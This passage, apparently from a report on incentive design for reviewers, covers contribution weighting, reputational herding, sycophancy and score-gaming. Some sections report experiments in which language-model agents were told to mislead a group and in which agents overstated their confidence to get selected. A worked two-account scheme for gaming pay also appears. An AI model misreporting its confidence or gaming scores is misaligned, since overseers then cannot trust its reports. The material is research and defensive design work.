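Budescu and Chen first tested the model on 104 yes-or-no questions about current events, which 1,233 volunteers had answered on a public website. They weighted only the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions, because a shorter record mostly reflects luck. The scores below equal 100 × (1 − Brier loss), so someone who always forecasts 0.5 scores 75.

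| Aggregate | Average score |
|---|---|
| Equal weights, all 420 judges | 83.73 |
| Weights based on accuracy, all 420 judges | 77.35 |
| Weights based on accuracy, top 220 judges | 80.07 |
| Equal weights, the 220 positive contributors | 86.46 |
| Contribution weights, the same 220 | 88.26 |

Weighting judges by their contribution cut the loss by about 28 per cent compared with equal weights. About 60 per cent of that gain came from dropping some judges, and 40 per cent from weighting the rest.

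According to Budescu and Chen, contribution weights outperform accuracy weights because judges tend to be right and wrong on the same questions. A judge who answers easy questions correctly looks accurate but contributes little, because the crowd would have been right anyway. Contribution weights favor judges who were right when the crowd was wrong.

The weights for each question were based on the other 103, including some settled later. A stricter test on 90 new questions used weights based only on earlier results. The score rose from 83.56 with equal weights to 87.90, and the model did better on 71 of the 90 questions. On the 16 economic questions, however, separate weights for that subject reduced the score from 83.73 to 78.59.

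In *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*, Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues report a larger test from a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. They compared the three kinds of weights in four groups of volunteers in each of two years, and contribution weights scored highest in all eight comparisons. Compared with equal weights, contribution weights reduced the loss by 48 to 64 per cent in the first year and by 10 to 38 per cent in the second. The smallest gain was in the second year among forecasters who worked in teams, where equal weights already scored about 95.

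Accuracy weights beat equal weights in seven of those eight comparisons, so their poor performance in the first study may not be typical. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) reports that, in predicting an epidemic in the United States, performance weights improved computer models' forecasts of deaths, but not human forecasts or a mixture of the two. The weights made little difference to forecasts of cases.

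No weighting can help much when the whole panel lacks knowledge. When Budescu and Chen also applied their model to a European Central Bank survey of professional forecasters, contribution weights raised the score for inflation from 57.86 to 60.97. The score for economic growth rose from 53.39 to 54.48, still below the 57.15 earned by giving every outcome the same probability.

On inflation, a plain average of the six best contributors scored 62.57, more than any weighted version. Budescu and Chen tried many group sizes and six scored best, so some of that advantage is probably luck. Still, a company with short records could reasonably choose a small group of proven contributors and weight them equally.

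### Multiplicative weights

The company can also adjust the weights after every program. Under *multiplicative weights*, everyone starts with a weight of 1, and after each checked case the company multiplies an evaluator's weight by

1 − ηL,

where L is the evaluator's loss, between 0 and 1, and η sets how fast the weights change.

Suppose the three reviewers who reported fault probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 give the same reports on three programs in a row, and all three programs turn out to be faulty. On each program, the dissenter has a Brier loss of 0.04 and the other two have losses of 0.64, so with η = 0.5 the update multiplies her weight by 0.98 and theirs by 0.68.

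| Program | Weight of each of the others | Dissenter's weight | Dissenter's share | Group's forecast | Group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 42% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 51% | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Next | 0.31 | 0.94 | 60% | 0.56 | – |

By the third program, the group considers a fault more likely than not, although two of its three members still disagree. Three results are too few to distinguish skill from luck, so a real scheme should use a much smaller η. *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (2017) describes a similar rule in which everyone keeps an equal weight when the rate is zero, and the group follows the person with the best record when the rate is very high.

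The rule limits how badly the group can do, whatever order the programs come in. If the best of n evaluators has a total loss of L* and η is at most ½, the group's total loss is at most

(1 + η)L* + ln(n)/η.

The best evaluator's loss limits the group's loss, because each group loss shrinks the total weight, which can never fall below the best evaluator's own weight. With three evaluators and η = 0.1, if the best one loses 100 points over 1,000 programs, the group loses at most 121.

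But multiplicative weights reward accuracy, not contribution, so reviewers who copy the best one keep as much weight as she does.

### When weight feeds on itself

Measuring contribution on the weighted aggregate makes an evaluator's contribution depend on the weight she already has. A principal might still prefer this measure, since the weighted aggregate is the forecast it uses. Suppose the others' combined forecast is 0.2, the dissenter says 0.8, and the fault is real. Her contribution is 0.28 if she has a third of the weight, 0.45 if she has 60 per cent, and only 0.01 if she has 1 per cent. The same report therefore counts for more than 40 times as much at 60 per cent as at 1 per cent.

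If reviewers' next weights depend on these contributions, the effects of early luck can become permanent, because a reviewer with no weight contributes zero however good her judgement becomes. Numerai's first attempt at True Contribution had the same flaw for participants with small stakes.

Budescu and Chen measure contribution on the unweighted average, which still includes judges with zero weight, so those judges can regain influence as soon as their records improve. Among 76 inflation forecasters with at least ten predictions, 15 had poor scores overall but a positive mean contribution, and they received weight in 63 per cent of periods. Some started badly and improved, while others did the reverse.

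The drawback of this solution is that the company no longer measures what a reviewer adds to the verdict it will use. A reviewer can therefore earn weight by offsetting the errors of colleagues whose reports the company already ignores.

Multiplicative weights don't have this feedback, because a reviewer's loss depends only on her own report. But reviewers who lose influence can still be slow to regain it. After 20 programs like those in the table, the two other reviewers would have about 0.1 per cent of the weight between them. If the programs then changed so that these two were right and the dissenter was wrong, they would need about 18 more programs to get back to half the weight. If the company never let anyone's share fall below 5 per cent, they would need about six, but poor reviewers would always keep some influence.

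The company also has to keep asking low-weight reviewers for their opinions, because otherwise it won't learn if they improve.

### Credibility scores for groups of language models

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, use changing weights to protect a group of language models from members that try to mislead it. Each model, or agent, starts with a credibility score of, for example, 0.5. The agents answer a question and usually discuss it, and a coordinator combines their answers with the credibility scores in view. A judge, which is another language model, gives the final answer a reward r between −1 and 1. It also gives each agent a contribution score c for its share in producing that answer. The credibility score C then becomes

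C(1 + ηcr).

An agent gains credibility when it did much to produce a good answer and loses it when it did much to produce a bad one. The researchers propose the Shapley value as the contribution score when agents don't communicate. The formula as printed doesn't suit that choice, because a harmful agent's Shapley value is already negative, and multiplying it by a negative reward would raise the agent's credibility.

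A contribution score from the judge measures influence, not whether an agent was right. In one of the researchers' examples, five agents settled on a wrong answer:

| Judge's contribution score | Change in credibility | What these agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (two agents) | −2% | Both started with the right answer |
| 0.20 (one agent) | None | Supported the group's wrong answer throughout |
| 0 (two agents) | +2% | Both finished with a different wrong answer |

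(These changes don't quite match the printed formula. They fit a version that subtracts an equal share, 0.2, from each contribution score, with η at about 0.1.) Ebrahimi and colleagues say the judge had recognised an adversary's influence in the discussion. Yet two agents gained credibility for having had no part in a failure, though their own answers were also wrong.

In the main experiments, three of the five agents were told to introduce subtle errors. When the coordinator saw the credibility scores, Qwen2.5 agents with randomly drawn communication links got 75.5 per cent of a set of school arithmetic problems right, 10.5 percentage points more than when it didn't. Most gains across models and tasks were between 5 and 26 points, but Mistral agents did 7 points worse on one set of research questions.

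Simple majority voting did better than credibility scoring on the arithmetic problems. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that the judge misassigned contributions when the reasoning was complicated. Majority voting could succeed despite the hostile majority because adversaries sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion.

With credibility scoring, the group's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about mathematics and statistics stayed at about 31 per cent whether there were one or four adversaries, while the baseline never exceeded 24 per cent. The group still did only about six percentage points better than guessing, which would score 25 per cent because each question has four options.

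The results also depended heavily on the judge. Replacing it with a small Llama model reduced the Qwen agents' accuracy on arithmetic by 54 per cent. In a programming test, the original judge often gave full marks to code that didn't work. The group solved 12 to 16 per cent of the problems, compared with 32 per cent for a single agent before any discussion. A principal whose judge is good enough to run this scheme should check whether the judge would do better answering the questions itself.

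### Influence as a prize

Ebrahimi and colleagues never show agents their contribution scores, to prevent them from gaming the system. Secrecy is useful because reviewers can benefit from having influence. A reviewer with more weight may get more work, and someone with a stake in the verdict wants to control it.

Evaluators who want weight have the same reasons to misreport as evaluators who want money. The contribution-weighted model, for example, rewards exaggeration just as leave-one-out pay does. The volunteers in Budescu and Chen's first study had little reason to exaggerate, since the website's only explicit reward was a place on a leaderboard that counted accuracy and participation. The model's gains might shrink once participants know that contribution determines their weight.

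The temptation is stronger when an evaluator's stated confidence determines whether their judgment is used. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with six language-model agents that had each found material for a web search. Each agent stated the probability that its material was relevant, and the system used only the two agents with the highest probabilities. The researchers recorded each agent's confidence, then asked again under different rewards.

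When selection was the only reward, agents stated probabilities 0.218 higher on average than when they answered again without a reward. Of the agents that should have missed the cut-off, 95.8 per cent claimed enough confidence to pass it. Adding a Brier score reduced the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6 per cent of them still passed.

### Why a small lie near the cut-off pays

Suppose the company investigates only the two objections with the highest stated confidence. A reviewer believes her objection has a 0.60 chance of being right, and the second-highest confidence among her rivals is 0.65. Being selected is worth $1 to her, and the company also pays her $10 × (1 − Brier loss).

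If she says 0.66, she overstates her belief by 0.06 and her expected score payment falls by $10 × 0.06², or less than 4 cents. In return she gets the place worth $1. In general, if selection is worth b, the score payment is η × (1 − Brier loss), and she needs to overstate her belief by d to be selected, lying pays when

b > ηd².

At these prices, any lie of up to 0.32 is worthwhile. The company would have to raise the score payment from $10 to about $278 to deter the lie of 0.06, and to $2,500 if she needed to add only 0.02. No finite payment would deter every lie, because the cost of the lie shrinks with the square of its size while the prize stays the same.

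In the experiment, b and η were both 1, so in theory almost any successful lie increased an agent's payoff, and the agents that stayed honest gave up that gain. When Zhou and colleagues gave agents a table of the expected payoff from each possible report, 75.3 per cent passed the cut-off under the Brier score.

A gradual rule would reduce the problem. If a reviewer's influence were worth $1 times her stated probability, she would do best to overstate her belief by b/(2η), or 0.05. If everyone valued influence equally, they would all add the same 0.05 and the ranking wouldn't change. But the company may have time to investigate only two objections, which would make a cut-off unavoidable.

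### Compensation and the charge for displacing others

The direct remedy is for the company to charge each selected reviewer $1, the value of the prize. Selection then brings no net gain, and only the Brier score affects what a reviewer reports. Zhou and colleagues take this rule, *compensated proper scoring*, from Boutilier (2011).

Their own rule, *Audited Pivot Scoring*, adds a second payment and a second charge. If the two places are equally valuable, a selected reviewer pays $10 times the stated confidence of the person she displaced, and receives $10 if her objection proves right. A reviewer who believes 0.60 but overstates her confidence to displace the rival at 0.65 expects to receive $6.00 and pay $6.50, so she loses 50 cents as well as the 4 cents from the Brier score. If she really believed 0.70, she would expect to gain 50 cents. She can't lower the charge, because it depends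 only on what others report, so she expects to gain from being selected only when her true confidence is higher than her rival's stated confidence.

The extra terms matter when the company misjudges what selection is worth. If the real value is $1.05, a charge of $1 leaves a 5-cent prize. Lies of up to 0.07 are then profitable under compensated scoring. With the displacement charge, only lies of up to about 0.005 are profitable, because the expected loss grows in proportion to the size of the lie rather than its square.

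Random audits can replace full checking here too, provided the company also audits objections it didn't select. Zhou and colleagues calculated that auditing 10 per cent of cases, rather than all of them, made payments 15 to 30 times as variable.

They then tested the rules on language models, which were given the expected payoff of each report but were left to choose which one to make. In the table, distance means the gap between the reported probability and the agent's earlier belief.

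| Rule | Average distance | Wrongly passed the cut-off | Selection identical to honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Compensated proper scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both rules removed most of the exaggeration. The simpler rule kept reports closer to the agents' beliefs and reproduced the honest selection 7 percentage points more often. Agents chose the best-paying report 93.7 per cent of the time under the simpler rule and 86.7 per cent of the time under Audited Pivot Scoring. Audited Pivot Scoring had a slightly lower Brier loss, 0.403 against 0.412.

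Audited Pivot Scoring had a clearer advantage in simulations where a program chose the reports and made errors in calculating the payoffs. The errors changed the selection in 11.2 per cent of cases, compared with 18.6 per cent under compensated scoring. When the company misjudged the value of selection by 5 per cent, the honest selection was kept 46.5 per cent of the time under Audited Pivot Scoring and about 15 per cent under compensated scoring. A company that knows what selection is worth can therefore use compensated scoring, which is simpler, while one with only a rough estimate has a reason to add the displacement charge.

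Both rules assume agents care only about the current round. When weight accumulates, being selected today also brings influence later, and a human reviewer may value that influence for reasons the company can't observe. The company then can't calculate the right compensation, and reviewers close to the cut-off again have a reason to exaggerate.

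## Using reputation to deter sycophancy

An evaluator's *reputation* is what others believe about their ability or honesty, given their record. The company controls a reviewer's pay and the weight given to her reviews, but her next job may come from a client who knows only her reputation. Reputation can discourage sycophancy at no cost to the company, because a reviewer who approves faulty programs will look incompetent when the faults are discovered. But if clients see disagreement as a sign of incompetence, reputation makes sycophancy worse.

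### How sure a dissenter has to be

Suppose half of all reviewers are able and give the right verdict 90 per cent of the time, while the others are right 60 per cent of the time. A client rates each reviewer by the probability that the reviewer is able, which starts at 0.5. One right verdict raises the rating to 0.45/0.75 = 0.6, and one wrong verdict lowers it to 0.05/0.25 = 0.2.

A reviewer's colleagues have said "sound", but she thinks there is a probability p of a fault. If the truth always comes out, she expects a rating of 0.2 + 0.4p for saying "faulty" and 0.6 − 0.4p for agreeing. Saying "faulty" gives the higher expected rating whenever she thinks a fault is more than 50 per cent likely, so a reviewer who wants to look competent will say what she believes.

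Now suppose the client learns the truth only a quarter of the time. Otherwise it sees only the verdict, and rates a dissenter 0.4 and a conformer 0.5. If p is a reviewer's probability that there is a fault, she expects a rating of 0.35 + 0.1p for dissenting and 0.525 − 0.1p for agreeing, so she has to be more than 87.5 per cent sure before dissenting gives her the higher expected rating. A reviewer who is 85 per cent sure of a fault would keep it to herself.

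Some clients admire dissent instead. The last column of the table swaps the two ratings, giving an unverified dissenter 0.5 and a conformer 0.4.

| Chance that the truth comes out | Confidence needed if clients distrust dissent | Confidence needed if clients admire it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% |

When checks are rare, the same wish to look able produces conformity with one client and contrarianism with another.

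The client's distrust of dissenters needn't be prejudice. Suppose half of all programs are faulty, and a single colleague, who is right 75 per cent of the time, has called a program sound. If reviewers are honest and err independently, an able one contradicts him 30 per cent of the time and a less able one 45 per cent of the time. A client who knows nothing else should therefore rate a dissenter 0.4 and a conformer 0.56. If the truth came out only a quarter of the time, even a reviewer who was certain the program was faulty would then expect a better rating from conforming. So a client who assumes reviewers are honest, and reasons correctly from that assumption, would give them a reason to hide their disagreement.

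### Sharing the blame

Reviewers may conform even when the truth always comes out. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information.

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart or dumb, without knowing which, and receives a private signal about whether the investment will pay off. The signal is informative only if the manager is smart. The job market sees both decisions and the eventual profit before judging the managers. Scharfstein and Stein assume that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes, because they see parts of the same truth. A manager who is wrong along with a colleague may therefore be smart but unlucky. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, sums up the motive for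 herding as "share the blame".

An example with the two kinds of reviewer can show how strong this motive is. Suppose able reviewers always see the same thing, less able reviewers err independently, and half of all programs are faulty. If the client believes that both reviewers report what they saw, it rates the second reviewer as follows.

| Second reviewer | Turns out right | Turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
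| Agrees with the first | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Disagrees with the first | 0.55 | 0.09 |

If the first evaluator has said "sound" and the second has seen a fault, the two observations cancel out and the chance of a fault is 50 per cent. The second evaluator expects a rating of 0.32 if she reports the fault and 0.51 if she copies the first. She would have to be about 80 per cent sure there was a fault before reporting it.

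In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) show that Scharfstein and Stein's result doesn't require these shared mistakes, although Scharfstein and Stein thought it did. Without shared mistakes, the second manager is indifferent between copying and dissenting only if the initial odds take one particular value (even odds, in the symmetric case). If 60 per cent of programs are sound, and the first reviewer says "sound" but an equally reliable second reviewer sees a fault, the chance of a fault is 40 per cent. The second reviewer will say "sound", because that is more likely to prove right. But at the prices in the earlier example, the company wanted to hear about any fault that was more than 20 per cent likely. Ottaviani and Sørensen also prove that a long enough sequence of such managers always ends in herding, whatever the initial odds.

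The last problem arises even when the reputation market works properly. A record of right and wrong verdicts encourages people to give the more likely answer, but sometimes the company needs to hear about the less likely one. The company can ask for probabilities or pay separately for objections.

### Disagreeing to stand out

Reviewers are tempted to copy each other when clients have work for several able reviewers. Effinger and Polborn (2001) instead assume in *Herding and anti-herding* that an expert is most valuable when no other expert is smart. If being the only smart expert is valuable enough, the second expert always contradicts the first.

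Suppose a client will hire the second reviewer only if she is able and the first isn't, so she wants to maximise the probability the client assigns to this. With the same two kinds of reviewer, she can expect a probability of 0.32 if she reports a fault he missed and 0.17 if she copies him. If she has seen nothing wrong either, she can expect 0.22 if she agrees with him and 0.15 if she invents a fault. This hiring rule therefore makes her honest in both cases.

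It stops doing so if able reviewers are right only 70 per cent of the time. She then gets at least 0.26 for disagreeing and at most 0.22 for agreeing, whatever she saw and whatever the truth turns out to be. When ability makes little difference to accuracy, being right is only weak evidence that she is able. But a disagreement still proves that the two reviewers aren't both able, which helps her.

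Managers who receive the reviews can also want to look independent. In *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, Levy (2004) finds that decision makers who care about their careers contradict public information and other people's recommendations too often. Some don't consult advisers even when advice is free. Advisers who care only about the outcome then slant their recommendations because they expect the decision maker to misuse them. Protecting the reviewers' independence won't help much if the manager has this motive.

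### Lying to look unbiased

A client may worry less about a reviewer's ability than about her honesty. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that a reputation for honesty is not a perfect cure for sycophancy, because wanting one can make an honest adviser lie.

In Morris's model, an adviser is either good, with the same aims as the decision maker, or biased towards one decision. The adviser gets an imperfect signal and sends a message, everybody later learns the truth, and then they play a second round. Biased advisers send one message more often than good ones do, so sending it always damages an adviser's reputation, even when the message proves correct.

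Suppose half of all programs are faulty, and a client believes that 80 per cent of reviewers are honest and the rest say "sound" about everything to please the developer. An honest reviewer's evidence is right 90 per cent of the time. If honest reviewers report what they see, the client's belief in a reviewer's honesty changes like this:

| Verdict | Program was sound | Program was faulty |
|---|---|---|
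| "Sound" | 80% → 78% | 80% → 29% |
| "Faulty" | 80% → 100% | 80% → 100% |

A reviewer who correctly approves a sound program loses reputation, while one who raises a false alarm clears herself of suspicion. Even an honest reviewer with no interest in status might therefore invent an objection in the first round, because clients listen more to people they trust and she wants the client to believe her in the second. In that second round, when reviewers no longer have a reputation to protect, a "sound" verdict from a reviewer with an 80 per cent rating raises the client's belief that the program is sound from 50 to 77 per cent. The same verdict from a reviewer with a 29 per cent rating would raise it only to 57 per cent.

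In the model, if an honest reviewer cares enough about her future influence, first-round verdicts convey no information. Honest reviewers raise false objections to distinguish themselves from sycophants, which makes objections less informative. Because clients no longer react much to either verdict, biased reviewers gain less by saying "sound" and start objecting as well.

Morris identifies two benefits that can offset this loss. Concern for reputation makes biased advisers behave better in the first round, and the decision maker may learn which advisers to trust in the second. Any of these three effects can be the largest. A company could reduce the loss by counting false objections against a reviewer as heavily as missed faults. Publishing a sycophancy score based only on cases in which the client was wrong would increase the loss.

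### Probabilities that protect a reputation

Reviewers who care mainly about looking well informed may not report their probabilities honestly, even when asked for them. *Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies an expert whose client updates its opinion of her after comparing her report with what turned out to be true.

The expert observes a signal s about the state of the world x, both between −1 and 1. Her ability t, between 0 and 1, is the chance that the signal comes from an informative source and not from pure noise. The probability density of the signal is

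½ (1 + stx).

If the client takes a reported signal m at face value, the expert's reputation rises with

mx / (1 + mxT),

where T is the average ability of experts.

If there are only two equally likely states, x = 1 for a fault and x = −1 for none, and T is 0.5, a reviewer with a signal of 0.8 believes there is a 70 per cent chance of a fault. Her expected reputation is highest if she claims a signal of 0.42, which corresponds to a 60 per cent chance. She moderates her report because a strong claim loses her more reputation when it is wrong than it gains her when it is right.

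The direction of the bias changes when people already expect a fault. If 80 per cent of similar programs are faulty and her signal is −0.2, she believes there is a 77 per cent chance that this one is faulty. She does best to report 88 per cent, as though her evidence had confirmed what everyone expected. Under a Brier score, she would report 70 per cent in the first case and 77 per cent in the second.

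A client who understands this won't take the reports at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that once both sides adjust, the expert can convey at most two distinct messages. She can tell the client which way her evidence points, but not how strongly, and if the initial odds are lopsided enough, she can't convey anything. When experts speak in turn, each one's advice makes the odds more lopsided for the next, until the experts stop conveying information even though the answer is still uncertain.

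Paying reviewers by a proper scoring rule still helps, but the company has to make a good score worth more to a reviewer than the reputation they would gain by misreporting. The same is true of the small lies near a selection cut-off.

### Analysts and experimental committees

Financial analysts are a good test of these models because their forecasts are public and can be checked against actual results within months. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, even after allowing for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus. Lamont (1995), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that economic forecasters made more radical forecasts as they became older and better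 established.

Both patterns fit the idea that a good reputation makes dissent less risky. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, which studies stock analysts, derives the same prediction from a model in which decision makers with a high reputation trust their own signals more and lose less if they are wrong. The finance model in *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) also has equilibria in which well-regarded intermediaries pay for their own information and poorly regarded ones herd. But the field evidence has other possible explanations. Experienced analysts may know more, which would also lead them further from the consensus, and forecasters who are still working in old age may have been bold from the start.

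A contest that rewards only the most accurate forecaster encourages forecasters to exaggerate how much they differ from others. A bold forecast may therefore be no more honest than one that follows the herd, which makes distance from the consensus an ambiguous measure. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation, competition and bias in one model and shows how researchers could estimate it from data.

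Laboratory experiments can control what people know. In the experiment in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them* (Renes and Visser, 2024), two-person committees chose whether to go ahead with a risky project, while other participants rated the members' ability. An able member always received a correct signal about the project and a less able member received a random one, so conflicting signals proved that at least one member was less able. An honest committee goes ahead only when both members have good news. The theory therefore predicts that committees with conflicting signals will go ahead to hide the conflict. If half of members are able and committees decide honestly, an observer should put the probability that a member is able at 0.60 after the committee goes ahead and 0.45 after it rejects the project.

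The raters did give higher ratings to committees that went ahead. But committees whose pay depended on the ratings hid conflicts no more often than committees whose pay didn't. The theory also predicts that members who care about their ratings will make statements that reveal nothing about their ability, and that raters will ignore those statements. In fact, about half of these members made statements that depended on their private signals, and raters gave more credit to committees that expressed more confidence. The ratings were considerably more informative about ability when raters could read the statements as well as see the decisions.

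People were thus more honest than the models assume, at least with laboratory stakes. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a related experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that participants reported more truthfully when the state of the world was more uncertain, as the theory predicts. A company should therefore expect less truthful reports on programs that everyone already believes to be sound.

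### How Community Notes awards standing

The social network X lets volunteers attach corrections, called Community Notes, to misleading posts. The scheme has no engineer who can establish the truth, so both the fate of a note and the standing of its raters depend on other raters. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the central idea in *Birdwatch*, which takes its title from the scheme's earlier name. The system models each rating as

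μ + a + b + fg.

Here μ is the overall average, a is the rater's tendency to rate notes as helpful, and b is the note's helpfulness. f and g place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the system infers from who usually agrees with whom. The system publishes a note if its b is high enough.

Suppose 90 raters belong to one camp and 10 to the other. The first note is supported by 90 per cent of the large camp and 10 per cent of the small one, and the second by 70 per cent of each. The first note has more support overall, 82 against 70 per cent, but the model attributes part of that support to viewpoint. If it gives the camps viewpoints of +1 and −1, the first note's rating apart from viewpoint is 0.5, halfway between 0.9 and 0.1, while the second's is 0.7.

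Agreement between usual opponents is better evidence than agreement between allies because opponents' judgments are less correlated. A company could find which of its reviewers or language models usually make the same mistakes, group them accordingly, and give more weight to agreement across groups than within them. This would not catch a misconception that the groups share.

Under the rules X had published by 2025, new contributors could only rate notes. They earned the right to write notes by reaching a Rating Impact score of five. The score rose when their ratings matched a note's eventual status and fell when they contradicted it. Writers gained standing when raters found their notes helpful, and could lose the right to write after too many unhelpful ones.

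Rewarding raters for matching a note's final status gives them some reason to conform. Suppose a match earns one point, a mismatch loses one, and a rater considers a note accurate but thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of ending up "not helpful". She expects to lose 0.4 points by rating it honestly and to gain 0.4 by rating it "not helpful". If she doesn't want to lie, she can skip the note, but then the system loses her opinion.

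Two features of the score limit the problem. It counts only ratings made before a note's status became public, so a rater can't wait and copy it. To predict the status, she also has to consider what both camps will accept, so she can't as easily just follow her own side. But a rater who alone knows that a popular note is wrong is in the same position as the reviewer who found the hidden fault. If she has to earn five points before she can write notes, she has a reason to start with easy cases. X could weaken this incentive by having experts check a random sample of notes and scoring ratings against their findings.

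### New identities and AI agents

The curl project found that a bad reputation deters only people who can't easily get rid of it. Suppose that reviewers can open new accounts for free, and that they keep doing so until they get the first verdict on an account right. With the two kinds of reviewer from the beginning of this section, able ones open 1/0.9 = 1.11 accounts on average and less able ones 1/0.6 = 1.67. Only 40 per cent of new accounts then belong to able reviewers, so a client should rate a newcomer 0.4 instead of 0.5.

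A right first verdict now raises the rating only to 0.5, the share of able reviewers in the population. It is no evidence of ability, because everyone gets one eventually. The difference between a right and a wrong verdict shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1.

With AI agents, resets can happen by accident. An operator may alter a model's judgement by changing its instructions or tools while keeping its name, and can shed a bad record by changing only the name. The company should therefore attach each record to an accountable operator and to the exact model version, instructions and tools. When any of these changes, it can retest the agent on programs with inserted faults before deciding how much of the old record still applies. Agents can be tested faster than people. After 1,000 checked verdicts, the company would know the accuracy of a 90-per-cent-accurate agent to within about two percentage points,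 provided the cases are independent.

A language model usually starts each task without any memory of the last. Even a permanent record of its verdicts therefore can't deter it from sycophancy unless somebody includes the record in its instructions or uses it in training.

Experiments with reputation among language models have mostly changed how groups treat their members. Kasprova and colleagues' sycophancy rankings and Ebrahimi and colleagues' credibility scores helped groups decide which members to trust, but neither experiment tested whether a model gives more honest verdicts when its own reputation is at stake. The agents in Zhou and colleagues' tests exaggerated their confidence when the reward was being selected, so telling a model that its future work depends on its reputation could easily make its verdicts less honest.

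### Who sees the record, and when

The dissenter in the first example needed to be 87.5 per cent sure because the client judged her by her verdict even when nobody had checked the program. If the company publishes only checked results, an unchecked verdict leaves her rating at 0.5 whichever way she voted. She can then expect a higher rating from dissenting whenever she is more than 50 per cent sure of a fault, whatever the audit rate. But the incentive weakens as audits become rarer. A reviewer who is 90 per cent sure of a fault expects her rating to be 0.32 higher for reporting it if the company checks every program, but only 0.08 higher if it checks a quarter of them.

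Publishing the verdict alongside the result can also do harm. In an example from *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005), half of all agents are good and the two states of the world are equally likely. Good agents always recognise the first state but can only guess at the second, while bad agents guess in both.

Suppose the first state is that the program is faulty. If clients see a reviewer's verdict as well as the truth, they will take "faulty" as the mark of a good reviewer. Clients who assume that everyone reports honestly would rate her 2/3 for calling a faulty program "faulty" and 0 for calling it "sound". They would rate her 1/2 for either verdict on a sound program. Saying "faulty" never gets her a lower rating than saying "sound", so every reviewer says it about every program and is right half the time. If clients see only whether she was right, they rate her 3/5 for a right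 verdict and 2/5 for a wrong one. She then reports what she sees and is right five times in eight. Clients also learn something about her ability, which they can't do when everyone gives the same verdict.

The company should publish each reviewer's results separately, without showing what colleagues said about the same program, so that being wrong along with others no longer protects a reviewer's reputation. In the shared-blame example, a client who saw only the second reviewer's result would rate her 0.6 if she was right and 0.2 if she was wrong, so she would again speak up whenever she was more than 50 per cent sure.

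Reviewers should also submit their first verdicts before they see anyone else's. They may then need to discuss the program, and publicity can interfere with that discussion. Renes and Visser cite an experiment by Fehrler and Hughes (2018), which found that transparency discouraged committee members from sharing information and made them unwilling to change their minds. They also cite Falk and Zimmermann (2017), who found that people who stick to their choices earn a better reputation but sometimes make worse decisions as a result. The company can keep the first verdicts and the discussion private, and score the first and final verdicts separately once it knows the truth. A reviewer who changes her mind for a good reason then gets a better score for her final verdict and doesn't have to defend her first one in public.

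The company itself will know who said what, and it decides whom to hire again. Reviewers will find it hard to verify its promise to judge them only on checked results, especially if the manager who reads their objections also chooses the next panel. The promise would be more believable if someone who sees only the scores chose the panel.

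## Testing the scheme against gaming

When pay, weight and future work all depend on a score, some reviewers will look for ways to raise it without improving the company's verdicts. A reviewer acting alone can vote against the majority, submit a finding twice, send in guesses or overstate confidence near a cut-off. Other attacks need a second account, an accomplice, a rival to harm or a judge who is easy to persuade.

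### Two accounts that stage a rescue

Suppose the company takes a simple average and pays leave-one-out contributions. An honest reviewer puts the probability of a fault at 0.5, and a second participant knows the fault is real. If she reports 1 from a single account, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the loss falls from 0.25 to 0.0625, and she earns 0.1875.

She could instead open two accounts and report 0 from one and 1 from the other, which leaves the average at 0.5.

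| Account | Report | Average without it | Loss without it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reviewer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Saboteur | 0 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | −0.1875 |
| Rescuer | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | +0.3125 |

Her accounts earn 0.125 in total, less than the 0.1875 she would get for one honest report. The attack is therefore profitable only if the company doesn't charge for losses or lets her abandon the losing account, in which case she keeps the full 0.3125.

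Charging for losses doesn't stop a participant who knows nothing, though. If the program turns out to be sound, the two accounts swap scores and still earn 0.125 in total. The same participant would earn nothing by honestly reporting 0.5, so at $10 a point, opening a second account gains them $1.25 per program with no risk and no change to the forecast. With m other reviewers who average 0.5, the certain gain is 0.5/(m + 1)², which is 0.02 for four other reviewers and 0.005 for nine.

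In a large panel, someone who knows the answer can increase their total contribution by reporting it from two accounts. If nine colleagues average 0.5, one account that reports 1 contributes 0.048, while two such accounts contribute 0.070 between them.

The company should look for accounts whose reports mirror each other, and for accounts that lose steadily but keep taking part. It can also calculate how the loss changes when it removes a suspicious pair together. In the table, the loss is 0.25 with or without the pair, so their joint contribution is zero. But two honest reviewers who usually disagree could look much the same, and would lose pay if the company treated them as one person. So the company also needs other evidence, such as shared payment details.

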